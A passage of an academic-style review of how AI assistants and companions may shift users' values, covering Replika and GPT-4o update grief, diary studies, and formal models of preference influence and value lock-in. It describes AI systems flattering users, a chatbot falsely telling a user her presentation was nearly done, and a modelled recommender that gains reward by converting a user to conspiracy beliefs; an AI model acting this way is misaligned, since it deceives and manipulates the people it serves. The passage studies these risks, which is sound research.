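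Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with each form of potential more often than average. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments at odds with them, often because those users expressed regret. The above-average ratings fit the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people prefer sycophantic advice, but they are weaker evidence because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

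A company that trained its assistant purely on such ratings might make it more disempowering. Companies partly rely on preference models, which predict the reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and had the model pick the best. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the replies overall, so it didn't push Claude to be more disempowering, as raw ratings might have, but it didn't make Claude less so either.

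### When a company changes the chatbot

In February 2023, users of Replika, an AI companion app, found that their companions would no longer flirt with them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to an order from Italy's data protection authority, which cited reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had acted as lovers now answered, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

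In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues compared this event with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that was reportedly colder and less flattering. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum, according to the Harvard Gazette. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20 per cent of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, as did about 15 per cent of such posts about ChatGPT.

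According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), negative posts about Replika were above their earlier level on 29 of the 30 days after its change, and the main emotion was sadness. ChatGPT users were more often angry or surprised, and their complaints peaked immediately and declined faster. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users discovered the change themselves. The warning may have helped, but this comparison can't establish that because the products and the changes differ in so many other ways.

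These posts come from people who chose to write on Reddit and are probably heavier users than most. De Freitas expects ordinary users to react in the same way but less strongly, though nobody has tested this yet. An update brings upset people to a forum and gives contented ones no reason to post, so the share of negative posts doesn't measure the share of unhappy users. A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked only 350 by hand. The word "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

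The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main survey, Replika users expected to grieve more for their companion than for a favourite app, a car or a video game character. The only loss they expected to grieve more was that of a pet.

### Depending on a company's decisions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's access to an AI companion. In 11, the companion or the whole service disappeared. In others, the company limited how much people could talk to the companion or what they could talk about. Half the cases involved safety or regulation, and 11 involved the company's finances or organisation. For example, children lost Moxie, a companion robot, when a funding round collapsed and its maker shut down.

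For 19 of these cases, Do and colleagues used posts from the preceding 90 days, along with three unrelated forums, to predict how users would have written if nothing had changed. In the two weeks after a change, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately above the predicted level. Several of these effects were larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. But except where users lost access altogether, Do and colleagues included only changes with a documented negative reaction, so the average effect of all changes is probably smaller.

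The distress that follows an update is mostly a localised harm, since it has a date, a known cause and victims who can identify themselves. Unusually, though, a single decision by someone outside the relationship, such as a regulator in Rome, can end thousands of people's romances with AI systems on the same day.

De Freitas told Infobae that the harm comes from companies abruptly interrupting the bond, not from the bond itself. The updates are good evidence that abrupt interruptions cause harm. But the study can't establish that the bond itself is harmless, because it didn't compare attached users with similar people who had never formed an attachment. The bond also makes people vulnerable to the company.

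Users try to protect themselves from losing an AI companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions for how their companion should behave, to preserve the relationship when the model changes. Others ask the company to bring back the old version. In Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, people with AI companions said they were mourning GPT-4o even though OpenAI had tried to build its warmth into newer models.

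Such protests could make a harmful design difficult to withdraw. OpenAI had already rolled back one GPT-4o update because it made the model too flattering. If flattery helps people become attached to a model, and their attachment leads the company to keep it flattering, the harm helps sustain the design that caused it. The records show each step separately, but don't establish that one led to the next.

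### Words that spread after ChatGPT

Researchers can observe changes in language more easily than changes in values. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin studied transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words common in its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than earlier trends would have predicted. Speech is better evidence of an effect on people than writing, because a written text may contain sentences that the model produced, although a speaker may also be reading a script that ChatGPT drafted.

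Someone who starts saying "delve into" instead of "look into" may not have changed any of their judgments. They may also have picked the word up from a colleague and never used ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that using AI can make people's work more alike, but people can express different values in similar prose. People can also leave an AI's wording in place without agreeing with it, as some of the British adults who barely edited their paragraphs may have done.

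Wording would be better evidence if the words carried a judgment and people's choices changed with them. Suppose Maria's friends began to call ordinary selfishness "toxic" and ended friendships over it. They would be classifying behaviour differently and acting on the new classification, as doctors did after death was redefined. A researcher would still have to show that the word came from AI assistants, because people were calling their partners toxic well before ChatGPT existed.

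### Feeling more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, participants kept diaries and gave interviews, and the researchers observed them at home and at work. Participants most often said that AI had made them more capable. They felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, though one parent had learned enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating their son.

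These gains often mattered more to participants than mistakes did. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to create a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly told her that the presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because it had helped her recognise signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Rhonda's experience shows the risk of inferring harm from a transcript alone. The reply calling her religious community abusive looks much like the verdicts that Sharma and colleagues flagged, but she considers it one of the best things AI has done for her. People with unstable lives, such as those with little money or support, tended to report the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was also more common among vulnerable users. The people who could gain the most from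 an assistant may therefore also be the easiest for it to harm.

Beacock and colleagues work at Google and the consultancy Gemic. They recruited daily users, so people who had tried chatbots and given up were not in the study. They acknowledge that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability. Travis, who valued AI's help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

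Some of the reported gains affected other people. One participant credited AI with helping her get her manager fired. Another described using AI to build a personality profile from someone's LinkedIn page and plan an interview around it. Both felt more capable, but the study doesn't include accounts from the manager or the person profiled.

*Futuring Social Assemblages*, a three-phase design study with 24 participants, reports that AI meant to help with social life often made the problems between people worse and could threaten users' own agency and identity. The AI also created privacy harms for people whom users had involved without giving them a choice. A study this small can't show how common these problems are, but its findings give reason to doubt a design process that consults only the user.

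### Rare cases and the question of cause

Everyday records include events that are too rare or too harmful for an experiment. At a rate of one in 1,300 conversations, a trial in which 800 people each have one conversation would include, on average, less than one severe case of reality distortion potential. Researchers also couldn't ethically affirm a volunteer's delusions to see what happens. Some of the flagged conversations with Claude also lasted more than 100 exchanges, while participants in the experiment on quarrels had eight.

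But people choose when to talk to an AI, so cause is as hard to establish here as it was for heavy chatbot use in the trials. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a Finnish-led study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions often said they had turned to them during periods of loneliness or grief, or after a breakup, so some of the distress probably began before they used the AI.

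Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, surveyed 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Because the survey captured a single moment, it can't show whether the AI did little for lonely people or reduced loneliness in people who would otherwise have been much lonelier than the rest.

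The updates to Replika and ChatGPT are better evidence of cause, because the companies chose the dates independently of how users felt on those days. They show the effect of losing a companion but not of having had one, and someone who grieves for a companion may still have been better off for having had it.

None of these records tracks the same people's values over time. Researchers could do this with a company that releases a new version of its AI system to a randomly chosen half of its users first, as companies often do to test a product. Every few months, they could ask consenting users in both halves what they expect of a good friend, compare the answers with those users' conversations with the system, and ask the users' friends the same question.

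## Mathematical models and simulations of value change

Without long-term records of users' values, claims about AI's effects over many years rest partly on models. Researchers can use a model to show that a mechanism could produce an outcome under particular assumptions, as Granovetter did with his threshold model of practices that spread by imitation. Because the modeller chose those assumptions, researchers need other evidence to show that the mechanism operates in the world. Models are mainly useful for identifying which assumption the result depends on, so that researchers know what to measure.

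### An AI system that gains by changing what people want

Engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that stands for how well the system satisfies someone's preferences, and they assume that those preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what happens if the system can change them. Their decision process has five parts:

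M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible situations in the world, and A is the set of actions open to the system. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, including beliefs, moods and preferences. T gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action. R_θ is the score the person would give each action when in state of mind θ. An ordinary decision process has a single scoring rule, but here the person can score the same action differently at different times, and the system's actions affect which score it gets.

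In the simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system adds up the scores he gives at each of H steps. Leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one:

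−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Leaving Bob alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30). A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he would have strongly objected beforehand. Nobody has to program it to manipulate him, because changing his mind earns a higher score. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

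Making the system plan less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait attracts clicks today but disillusions people later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences score the system's actions.

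| Objective | Preferences that count | What the system does to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each step | Converts him, given three steps or more | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final | His at the end | Converts him, even with one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial | His at the start | Leaves him natural or keeps him influenced, depending on how he starts | Locks in the starting preferences |
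| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still reward bad influence in other cases |
| Constrained real-time | His at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | His now, ignoring the future | Leaves him natural or keeps him influenced | Allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
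| Privileged | Those of one state of mind that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Designers have to decide who is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every state of mind he could reach, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Chatbot companies commonly train their models on people's comparisons of finished replies. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final objective because people judge a reply after it has influenced them, which creates an incentive for flattery.

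The natural-shifts objective works well for Bob but fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Without the system, he would keep this ambition but never act on it. He would hate being a poet, so a system that serves the ambition pushes him into a life he scores at −10 per step and keeps him there.

The two strictest objectives avoid such mistakes, but they also rule out help that many people would welcome. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Someone may well think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but their scores are the same, so a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

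This is the paper's best argument, because it doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Any standard that separates Diana from Bob, such as whether the change bypassed their judgment or how it affected their health, requires information that isn't in the scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't directly represent a preference about being influenced, and suggest that adding such preferences might help.

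They also consider the objection that if Bob's scores are accurate, converting him must be right. That would follow only if scores can be added up over time and a score of 100 means the same to both Bobs. Pettigrew faced the same problem in averaging earlier and later values. Each Bob would also have a reason to exaggerate his scores to outvote the other.

The examples prove that every objective can fail, but they don't show how often this happens. They also assume that the designers know everyone's possible preferences and can define "doing nothing", which is hard to define for a recommender that has to show people something. Carroll and colleagues suggest that AI systems might still manage to help people acceptably without a theory of changing selves, as people already do for each other.

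### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Later work has tried to focus on value change itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026) proposed treating alignment as regulating how AI systems influence the development of preferences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extended the question from one user to a population of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant.

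In their model, a person's values V are a list of 60 numbers. E is the list of values that would suit current social conditions best, N is the average of the values of the person's neighbours, and M is the assistant's picture of the person's values. Apart from small random changes, each step updates V and M as follows:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V)

new M = M + λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls people towards its picture of them with strength α, experience pulls them towards E with strength w, and neighbours pull them with strength s. The assistant updates its picture at speed λ. Because the picture is an average of a person's past values, the assistant always pulls the person back towards those values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they concede that this usage isn't standard and that α could also be called AI influence.

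If social conditions change at a constant speed v, a person's values end up trailing behind them by

lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

The paper's default settings are v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1, and λ = 0.1. These give a lag of 0.04 without an assistant and 0.08 with one. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 0.24, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 0.08. An influential assistant therefore does little damage in this model if it adapts quickly to its user.

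When values lag behind conditions by a constant amount, they still change as fast as conditions do, so this isn't yet value lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the effect of a sudden shock always fades in the basic model. With the default settings, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 32 steps with one, and every 89 steps if α is 0.5. They describe strongly influenced people in one simulation as trapped after a shock, but the simulation ended 120 steps after that shock. If the gap halves every 89 steps, more than a third of it would remain at that point even if people were still recovering.

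Lock-in in the strict sense requires the lag to grow without limit. This happens as λ approaches zero, where the assistant never revises its picture of the user. Tomašev and colleagues use φ for the degree to which the assistant's picture replaces direct experience of social conditions. The lag also grows without limit as φ approaches 1, where people learn about the world only through the assistant. At φ = 0.9, with the other settings unchanged, the lag is 0.98, about twelve times its size at φ = 0.

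Social change can slow down too. In another extension, social conditions (E) move partly towards what people already value, as laws and institutions do. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, social conditions change at half the pace of the outside pressure without assistants and at a third of it with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. It would be easy to miss, because social conditions slow down as well, so the gap between people and their conditions is only a third larger with assistants in this example.

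A company's values can have a different effect. Suppose two groups live in conditions that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and every assistant also leans towards neutral values written by its developer. If the developer's values influence users as strongly as experience does, each group ends up halfway to neutral, even if the groups never meet.

### What the model assumes about AI use

Everyone in the model has an assistant that works in the same way. People use it more the better M matches V, whether or not M suits current conditions. With the default settings, the match is so close that people use the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it is as out of date as they are, and they show that sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch. In the basic equations,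 though, use affects only how well off people are. It doesn't change the pull α, so the trap doesn't itself alter anybody's values.

The paper's central theorem is that more influence always leaves people worse off when conditions are changing steadily. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the assistant has information only about the user's past, so it can never tell them anything useful about the present. A real assistant might tell someone about a change before their neighbours do, in which case some influence could shorten the lag.

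### Adaptive alignment

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant's influence should fall when its user has catching up to do:

rate of change of α = −ηα(gap)² + κ(α* − α)

The gap is the distance between the person's values and E. While the gap is large, the first term reduces α at a speed set by η. Once the gap is small, the second term returns α to its normal level α*. In a simulated shock, people whose assistants kept α at 0.8 stayed close to their old values, while people with adaptive assistants moved away from them. When only α was adjusted, the assistant's model of the user became outdated, and the assistant pulled people back toward their old values when its influence returned. Raising λ during the shock largely prevented this.

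Following this rule requires knowing E, or what the user ought to value. Tomašev and colleagues say that in practice the assistant would have to rely on indirect signals. They also admit that their model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them from the latter. An adaptive assistant would hold them to those values less strongly just when they needed that protection. E is what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged standard. Somebody must decide where values should go before adaptive alignment can reduce the lag.

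### A loop between users and a shared model

Personal assistants reinforce each user's own past values, whereas *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a single model that learns from all its users and then influences them. The paper defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, users get fresh evidence and also consult the AI, which bases its estimate on theirs. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice and become more certain, and the AI learns from their greater certainty.

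Let a be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated certainty, and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Lock-in to a false answer is certain if

(N − 1)ab > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which each pass through the loop multiplies certainty, so it works like g in the formula for recursive harm. When it is above 1, certainty grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything people learn later. When it is 1 or below, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1.

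This condition may be harder to satisfy than it looks, because a can shrink as the group grows. If the AI simply averaged 100 users, giving each a weight of 1/100, the left-hand side would equal b, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people discount individual opinions more in larger groups, and that fact-checking and an AI's independent sources of knowledge also work against lock-in. The theorem is about questions with a correct answer. Applied to values, it suggests that people could become alike and overconfident, but not that what they agree on is wrong.

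Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions according to a preset level of trust in it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, and this held across eight runs.

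Averaging can't explain such extremes. On one topic, whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring, individual opinions started balanced around 0.5 and ended near 0.9. The way the language model summarises or revises opinions must have pushed them there, and real people may behave differently. The simulated people also had no new evidence to consider, whereas lock-in matters most when evidence no longer changes anyone's mind.

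### The test on real conversations

The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They scored diversity from 0, if all the concepts were identical, to 1, if they were unrelated. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

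Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches the researchers could examine, but at the last switch, four of the five other measures showed no clear change. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures indicated lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

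This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version may differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of these differences could change what people write. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity dropped, and call their evidence preliminary. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect measure of values, since someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may be discussing it with friends.

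### Societies that need values to notice their problems

In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) of Delft University of Technology turn the pragmatist account of value change into an agent-based model, a simulation of many simple decision-makers. The model includes no AI assistants and treats values as belonging to a society rather than to individuals.

The agents use technologies to meet their society's needs and prefer those that best fit its values. Technologies also have side effects, which create moral problems that nobody notices at first. To recognise such a problem, agents need a relevant value. A society without environmental values, for instance, may burn coal for energy and not see the pollution as a moral problem. If the damage becomes undeniable, an environmental value emerges, and the society will probably switch to wind power once that is available. Societies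 in the model differ in how much they innovate, and therefore in how soon they find an alternative.

De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model many times and classified what happened. It reproduced four patterns they considered important:

- Societies always have values, and these are fairly stable. This is a real test of the account, because if values exist to solve moral problems, they might be expected to disappear once the problems are solved.
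- Some societies are more open to change than others.
- Moral revolutions occur, in which the importance of values changes greatly in a short part of a society's history.
- Lock-in occurs, in which a society keeps using a technology that is morally unacceptable.

The last of these differs from value lock-in. People may see clearly that a technology is wrong and still be unable to give it up, just as typists kept the QWERTY keyboard.

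De Wildt and van de Poel state that their approach doesn't address whether the model, or the theory behind it, is empirically adequate. It shows that the pragmatist account is consistent enough to produce familiar patterns, but other accounts might produce them too. Their choice of patterns also made the test easier, because they kept only those from a longer list that needed roughly the same kind of model. The model therefore didn't have to distinguish between particular values, such as privacy and sustainability.

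### Measurements that could separate the models

The models differ on which way technology pushes values because each starts from a different assumption about what people or machines respond to.

| Model | Direction of change | Assumption behind it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Towards preferences that produce high scores | The system plans ahead and can change its user | Whether training on long-term ratings changes users more than training on single replies |
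| Tomašev and colleagues | Towards the user's own past | The assistant learns only from that past | How strongly it pulls users back (α), how fast it registers change (λ), and how much it filters what they learn (φ) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Towards what other users already think | People treat the AI as an independent source | How much users and the model each discount the other's opinions (a and b) |
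| De Wildt and van de Poel | Towards values that address a technology's side effects | Severe problems eventually become obvious | How bad a problem gets before a new value spreads |

A study that recorded users' values at the start and again after a year could help distinguish these models. If users' values changed more slowly than those of similar people without an assistant but stayed as varied, that would favour the model of personal assistants. If users' values converged, that would favour the shared loop, unless they converged on the developer's published values instead of the users' own original average. Researchers could also take the AI away from some users and show them new evidence on a question. Tomašev and colleagues' equations imply that these users would then adapt at their normal speed, whereas users who had passed Qiu and colleagues' threshold would remain too certain to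 change their minds easily.

Companies could measure λ by checking how long an assistant takes to register that a user has changed. The speed at which people adapt without AI, w, is harder to measure but matters more for the timescale, because a step in these models could be a day or a year. If people normally took five years to close half the gap between their values and new conditions, they would take about eleven under the default settings. Surveys like those on cable television in Indian villages could give a rough value of w for a particular norm, but estimating α would require repeated surveys of the same AI users over several years.

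## Methods for anticipating changes in values

A survey that follows people for several years produces its results only after those people have come to rely on the technology. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they can see the effects, they have built habits, businesses and laws around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

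Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, considered the further difficulty that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it may have changed the values they use to judge those effects. An employer that waited five years to ask Tom and his colleagues about the glass doors would face this problem.

### Hard and soft impacts

Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2011), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, argued that most methods for assessing a new technology focus on hard impacts, the quantifiable effects on health, safety and the environment. Soft impacts are effects on people's roles and responsibilities, norms and values, and sense of who they are. One hard impact of prenatal ultrasound is miscarriage after amniocentesis, and one soft impact is the expectation that responsible parents have the scan.

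In *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*, Swierstra (2015) argues that soft impacts are becoming more prominent in rich societies, where people can afford to pursue self-realisation and technologies are part of their intimate lives. He considers these impacts morally ambiguous because technology and morality shape each other.

The distinction combines whether researchers can measure an effect with whether people agree that it is bad. Researchers can measure loneliness, as they did in the trial in which people gave up AI, and nearly everyone thinks it is bad. They could also count how many people still feel obliged to answer their friends personally, but they couldn't tell from the number whether a decline was a loss.

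### Technomoral scenarios

A technomoral scenario is a story about how a technology and the morality around it might change each other. Boenink and her colleagues developed the method because ordinary scenario studies treat morality as fixed. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, added in its description of the project that ordinary scenarios usually rely on technologists' assessments, so their moral side is poorly argued, and that they tend to depict societies in which nobody disagrees.

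*Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) summarises the method in three steps. Researchers first describe current morality in the relevant part of life, then work out which new controversies the technology might provoke, and finally imagine how each controversy might end, possibly with a changed value.

Scenario writers can draw on arguments that recur in debates about new technologies. In *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009), Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink used these recurring patterns, which they called a "grammar". For example, some people say that the technology is nothing new, others warn of a slippery slope, and others say that everyone will get used to it. Scenario writers use these arguments to write alternative stories for public discussion. Boenink and her colleagues wrote one about nanotechnology in medicine and the rules for experiments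 on humans.

The duty to reply personally to friends would make a suitable subject. People today expect a friend to answer them, and to write the answer personally if the matter is serious. Most accept a birthday card with a printed verse, but many would be offended by a letter of condolence that someone else had written.

Suppose that AI assistants begin to answer messages in their users' own style. Maria's friend Ana writes that her father has died, and within a minute Maria's assistant sends a kind reply. Ana finds out a month later and is hurt. Maria says that Ana got comfort when she needed it. Another friend compares the message to a printed card, and Ana answers that a card doesn't pretend to be anything else. The controversy could end in several ways:

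- **The duty is divided.** People let assistants handle practical messages, but think it dishonest to use one secretly for grief, love or an apology.
- **The duty lapses.** Friends want a quick answer and don't care who wrote it. Writing one yourself is a charming extra.
- **The duty moves.** Since an assistant could have written any message, messages no longer count as attention, and friends owe each other a phone call or a visit.

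In the last ending, the norm has changed but the value behind it, paying attention to one's friends, may be the same as before. The scenario also highlights a design decision that might otherwise look minor, whether the recipient can see that an assistant wrote the message. A label would make the first ending more likely. Without a label, people might grow suspicious of every message, which would favour the third ending.

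### Axiological futurism and realistic possibilities

Scenario writers may fail to imagine some futures. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher (2021) proposed a more systematic study of the future of values, which would explore the "axiological possibility space", the range of value systems (axiologies) that people might come to hold.

In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) describes how Danaher divides a moral framework into four parts: a list of what is good and bad, an account of who can act morally and who deserves moral concern, a ranking of these elements, and a pattern for distributing goods, such as giving everybody enough. Any of these could change. To explore one value, a researcher identifies the dimensions on which people's conceptions of it differ and lists the combinations. Danaher's example is equality, which can mean equal opportunities, equal outcomes, both or neither.

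The duty to reply could vary in whether friends expect personal effort and whether they expect speed.

| | Speed expected | Speed not expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort expected** | A prompt reply in one's own words | A personal letter, however late |
| **Effort not expected** | An instant reply from anyone's assistant | Messages hardly matter |

The table includes a possibility that isn't in the scenario, in which friends treasure a personal letter and are happy to wait for it. But it leaves out the scenario's first ending, in which different messages call for different replies. A third dimension could add that ending, but each yes-or-no dimension doubles the number of combinations, so ten dimensions give 1,024.

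Most of those combinations would be far-fetched. Danaher's example is a world that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He proposed narrowing the combinations down with evidence from psychology, history and other fields, and with philosophers' lists of goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health. Hopster thinks the lists are too static. Sustainability, for instance, doesn't reduce to anything on them.

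Hopster would restrict the inquiry to realistic possibilities. A possible future is realistic if it is compatible with what we know and has some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world fails because it has no such support. The lapse of the duty to reply has precedents, since chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West, and so has birth outside marriage in England. Hopster also suggests looking for signs of coming change, but he says researchers don't yet know whether moral disagreement is such a sign, or whether long-stable values will remain stable. In *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, Lundgren (2023) likewise argues that the field should concentrate on disagreements and on comparing value systems.

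Many possibilities would still pass this test, so Hopster borrows a lesson from climate research. Climate modelling has suggested that a collapse of the Atlantic Gulf Stream this century is highly unlikely, but it would be so harmful that policymakers need to consider it. He therefore advises designers to start with the changes in values that would do the most damage and then ask whether they are realistic, instead of ranking all changes by likelihood. A designer of AI assistants might begin with housebound people, for whom messages are a large part of friendship and who would lose the most if the duty lapsed. But the designer must first decide what counts as damage, and people with different values will start with different risks.

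### Reading the first reactions

Kudina and Verbeek tried to study a technology neither too early nor too late, by reading online discussions of Google Glass from when few people had a pair. They found that people were already redefining privacy as more than control over data. Van der Weij and colleagues add that someone at dinner might be uncomfortable sitting opposite a person wearing the glasses even if the glasses weren't recording. Better protection for the recordings wouldn't address that discomfort.

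At this stage, people are reacting to a real product that its makers can still change. Kudina and Verbeek called their approach a "modest and empirically informed form of anticipation". It is a middle way through the Collingridge dilemma because researchers don't have to forecast in ignorance or wait decades. It also partly solves the problem of changing values, since researchers can record what people think while the old and new meanings coexist.

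But people who comment online aren't typical, and some of them may have been reacting to publicity rather than to anyone they had met wearing the glasses. First reactions can also fade, as the early moral objections to anaesthesia did. Google stopped selling the glasses to the general public in 2015, so nobody found out whether the new ideas of privacy would have survived years of use. With AI assistants, the middle period may be very short unless the company releases a new feature to a small group first and listens to their reactions before releasing it more widely.

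### Emotions as signals

The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that risk assessors should treat people's feelings about a technology as information instead of dismissing them as irrational. A standard assessment multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so it gives the same result for two activities that each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, even if people chose one and had the other imposed on them. Roeser argues that emotions such as indignation and sympathy can alert assessors to what the calculation omits, including consent, fairness and whether there was a better alternative.

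An assessor who followed this proposal would ask people what they feel, what the feeling is about, and whether the facts support it. Suppose Ana is hurt because she thinks Maria read her message and couldn't be bothered to answer. If Maria never saw it, that hurt is based on a mistake. Ana may still mind that only a machine read her message, which is an objection to the product, not to Maria.

Technologies also influence the emotions people have about them, though. According to Van der Weij and colleagues, social media may create a negative emotional climate that makes people care more about security, so alarm about a threat may come from the platform itself. AI assistants may cause the opposite problem, since people who enjoy flattery may never feel uneasy about it. Emotions are therefore a better guide to intrusive technologies than to pleasant ones, unless the assessor also asks people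 like Ana, who didn't choose the product.

### Designing for values that may change

Engineers can also prepare for changes in values without knowing which changes will occur. Van der Weij and colleagues call this design for value change. A new value may emerge, or an existing one may become relevant, as health did for wind turbines once neighbours complained about the noise. People may also give a value higher priority, understand it differently or translate it into different requirements.

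Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three design strategies:

- An adaptable design is one that people can alter later, such as an app with settings.
- A design that is flexible in use stays the same but serves different purposes, like a thermostat that people can also set by hand.
- A value-robust design works acceptably under several sets of values, instead of being the best under the present one.

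To make a value-robust design, engineers list the sets of values people might come to hold and score each option under each set. They can draw these sets from scenarios or computer simulations. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

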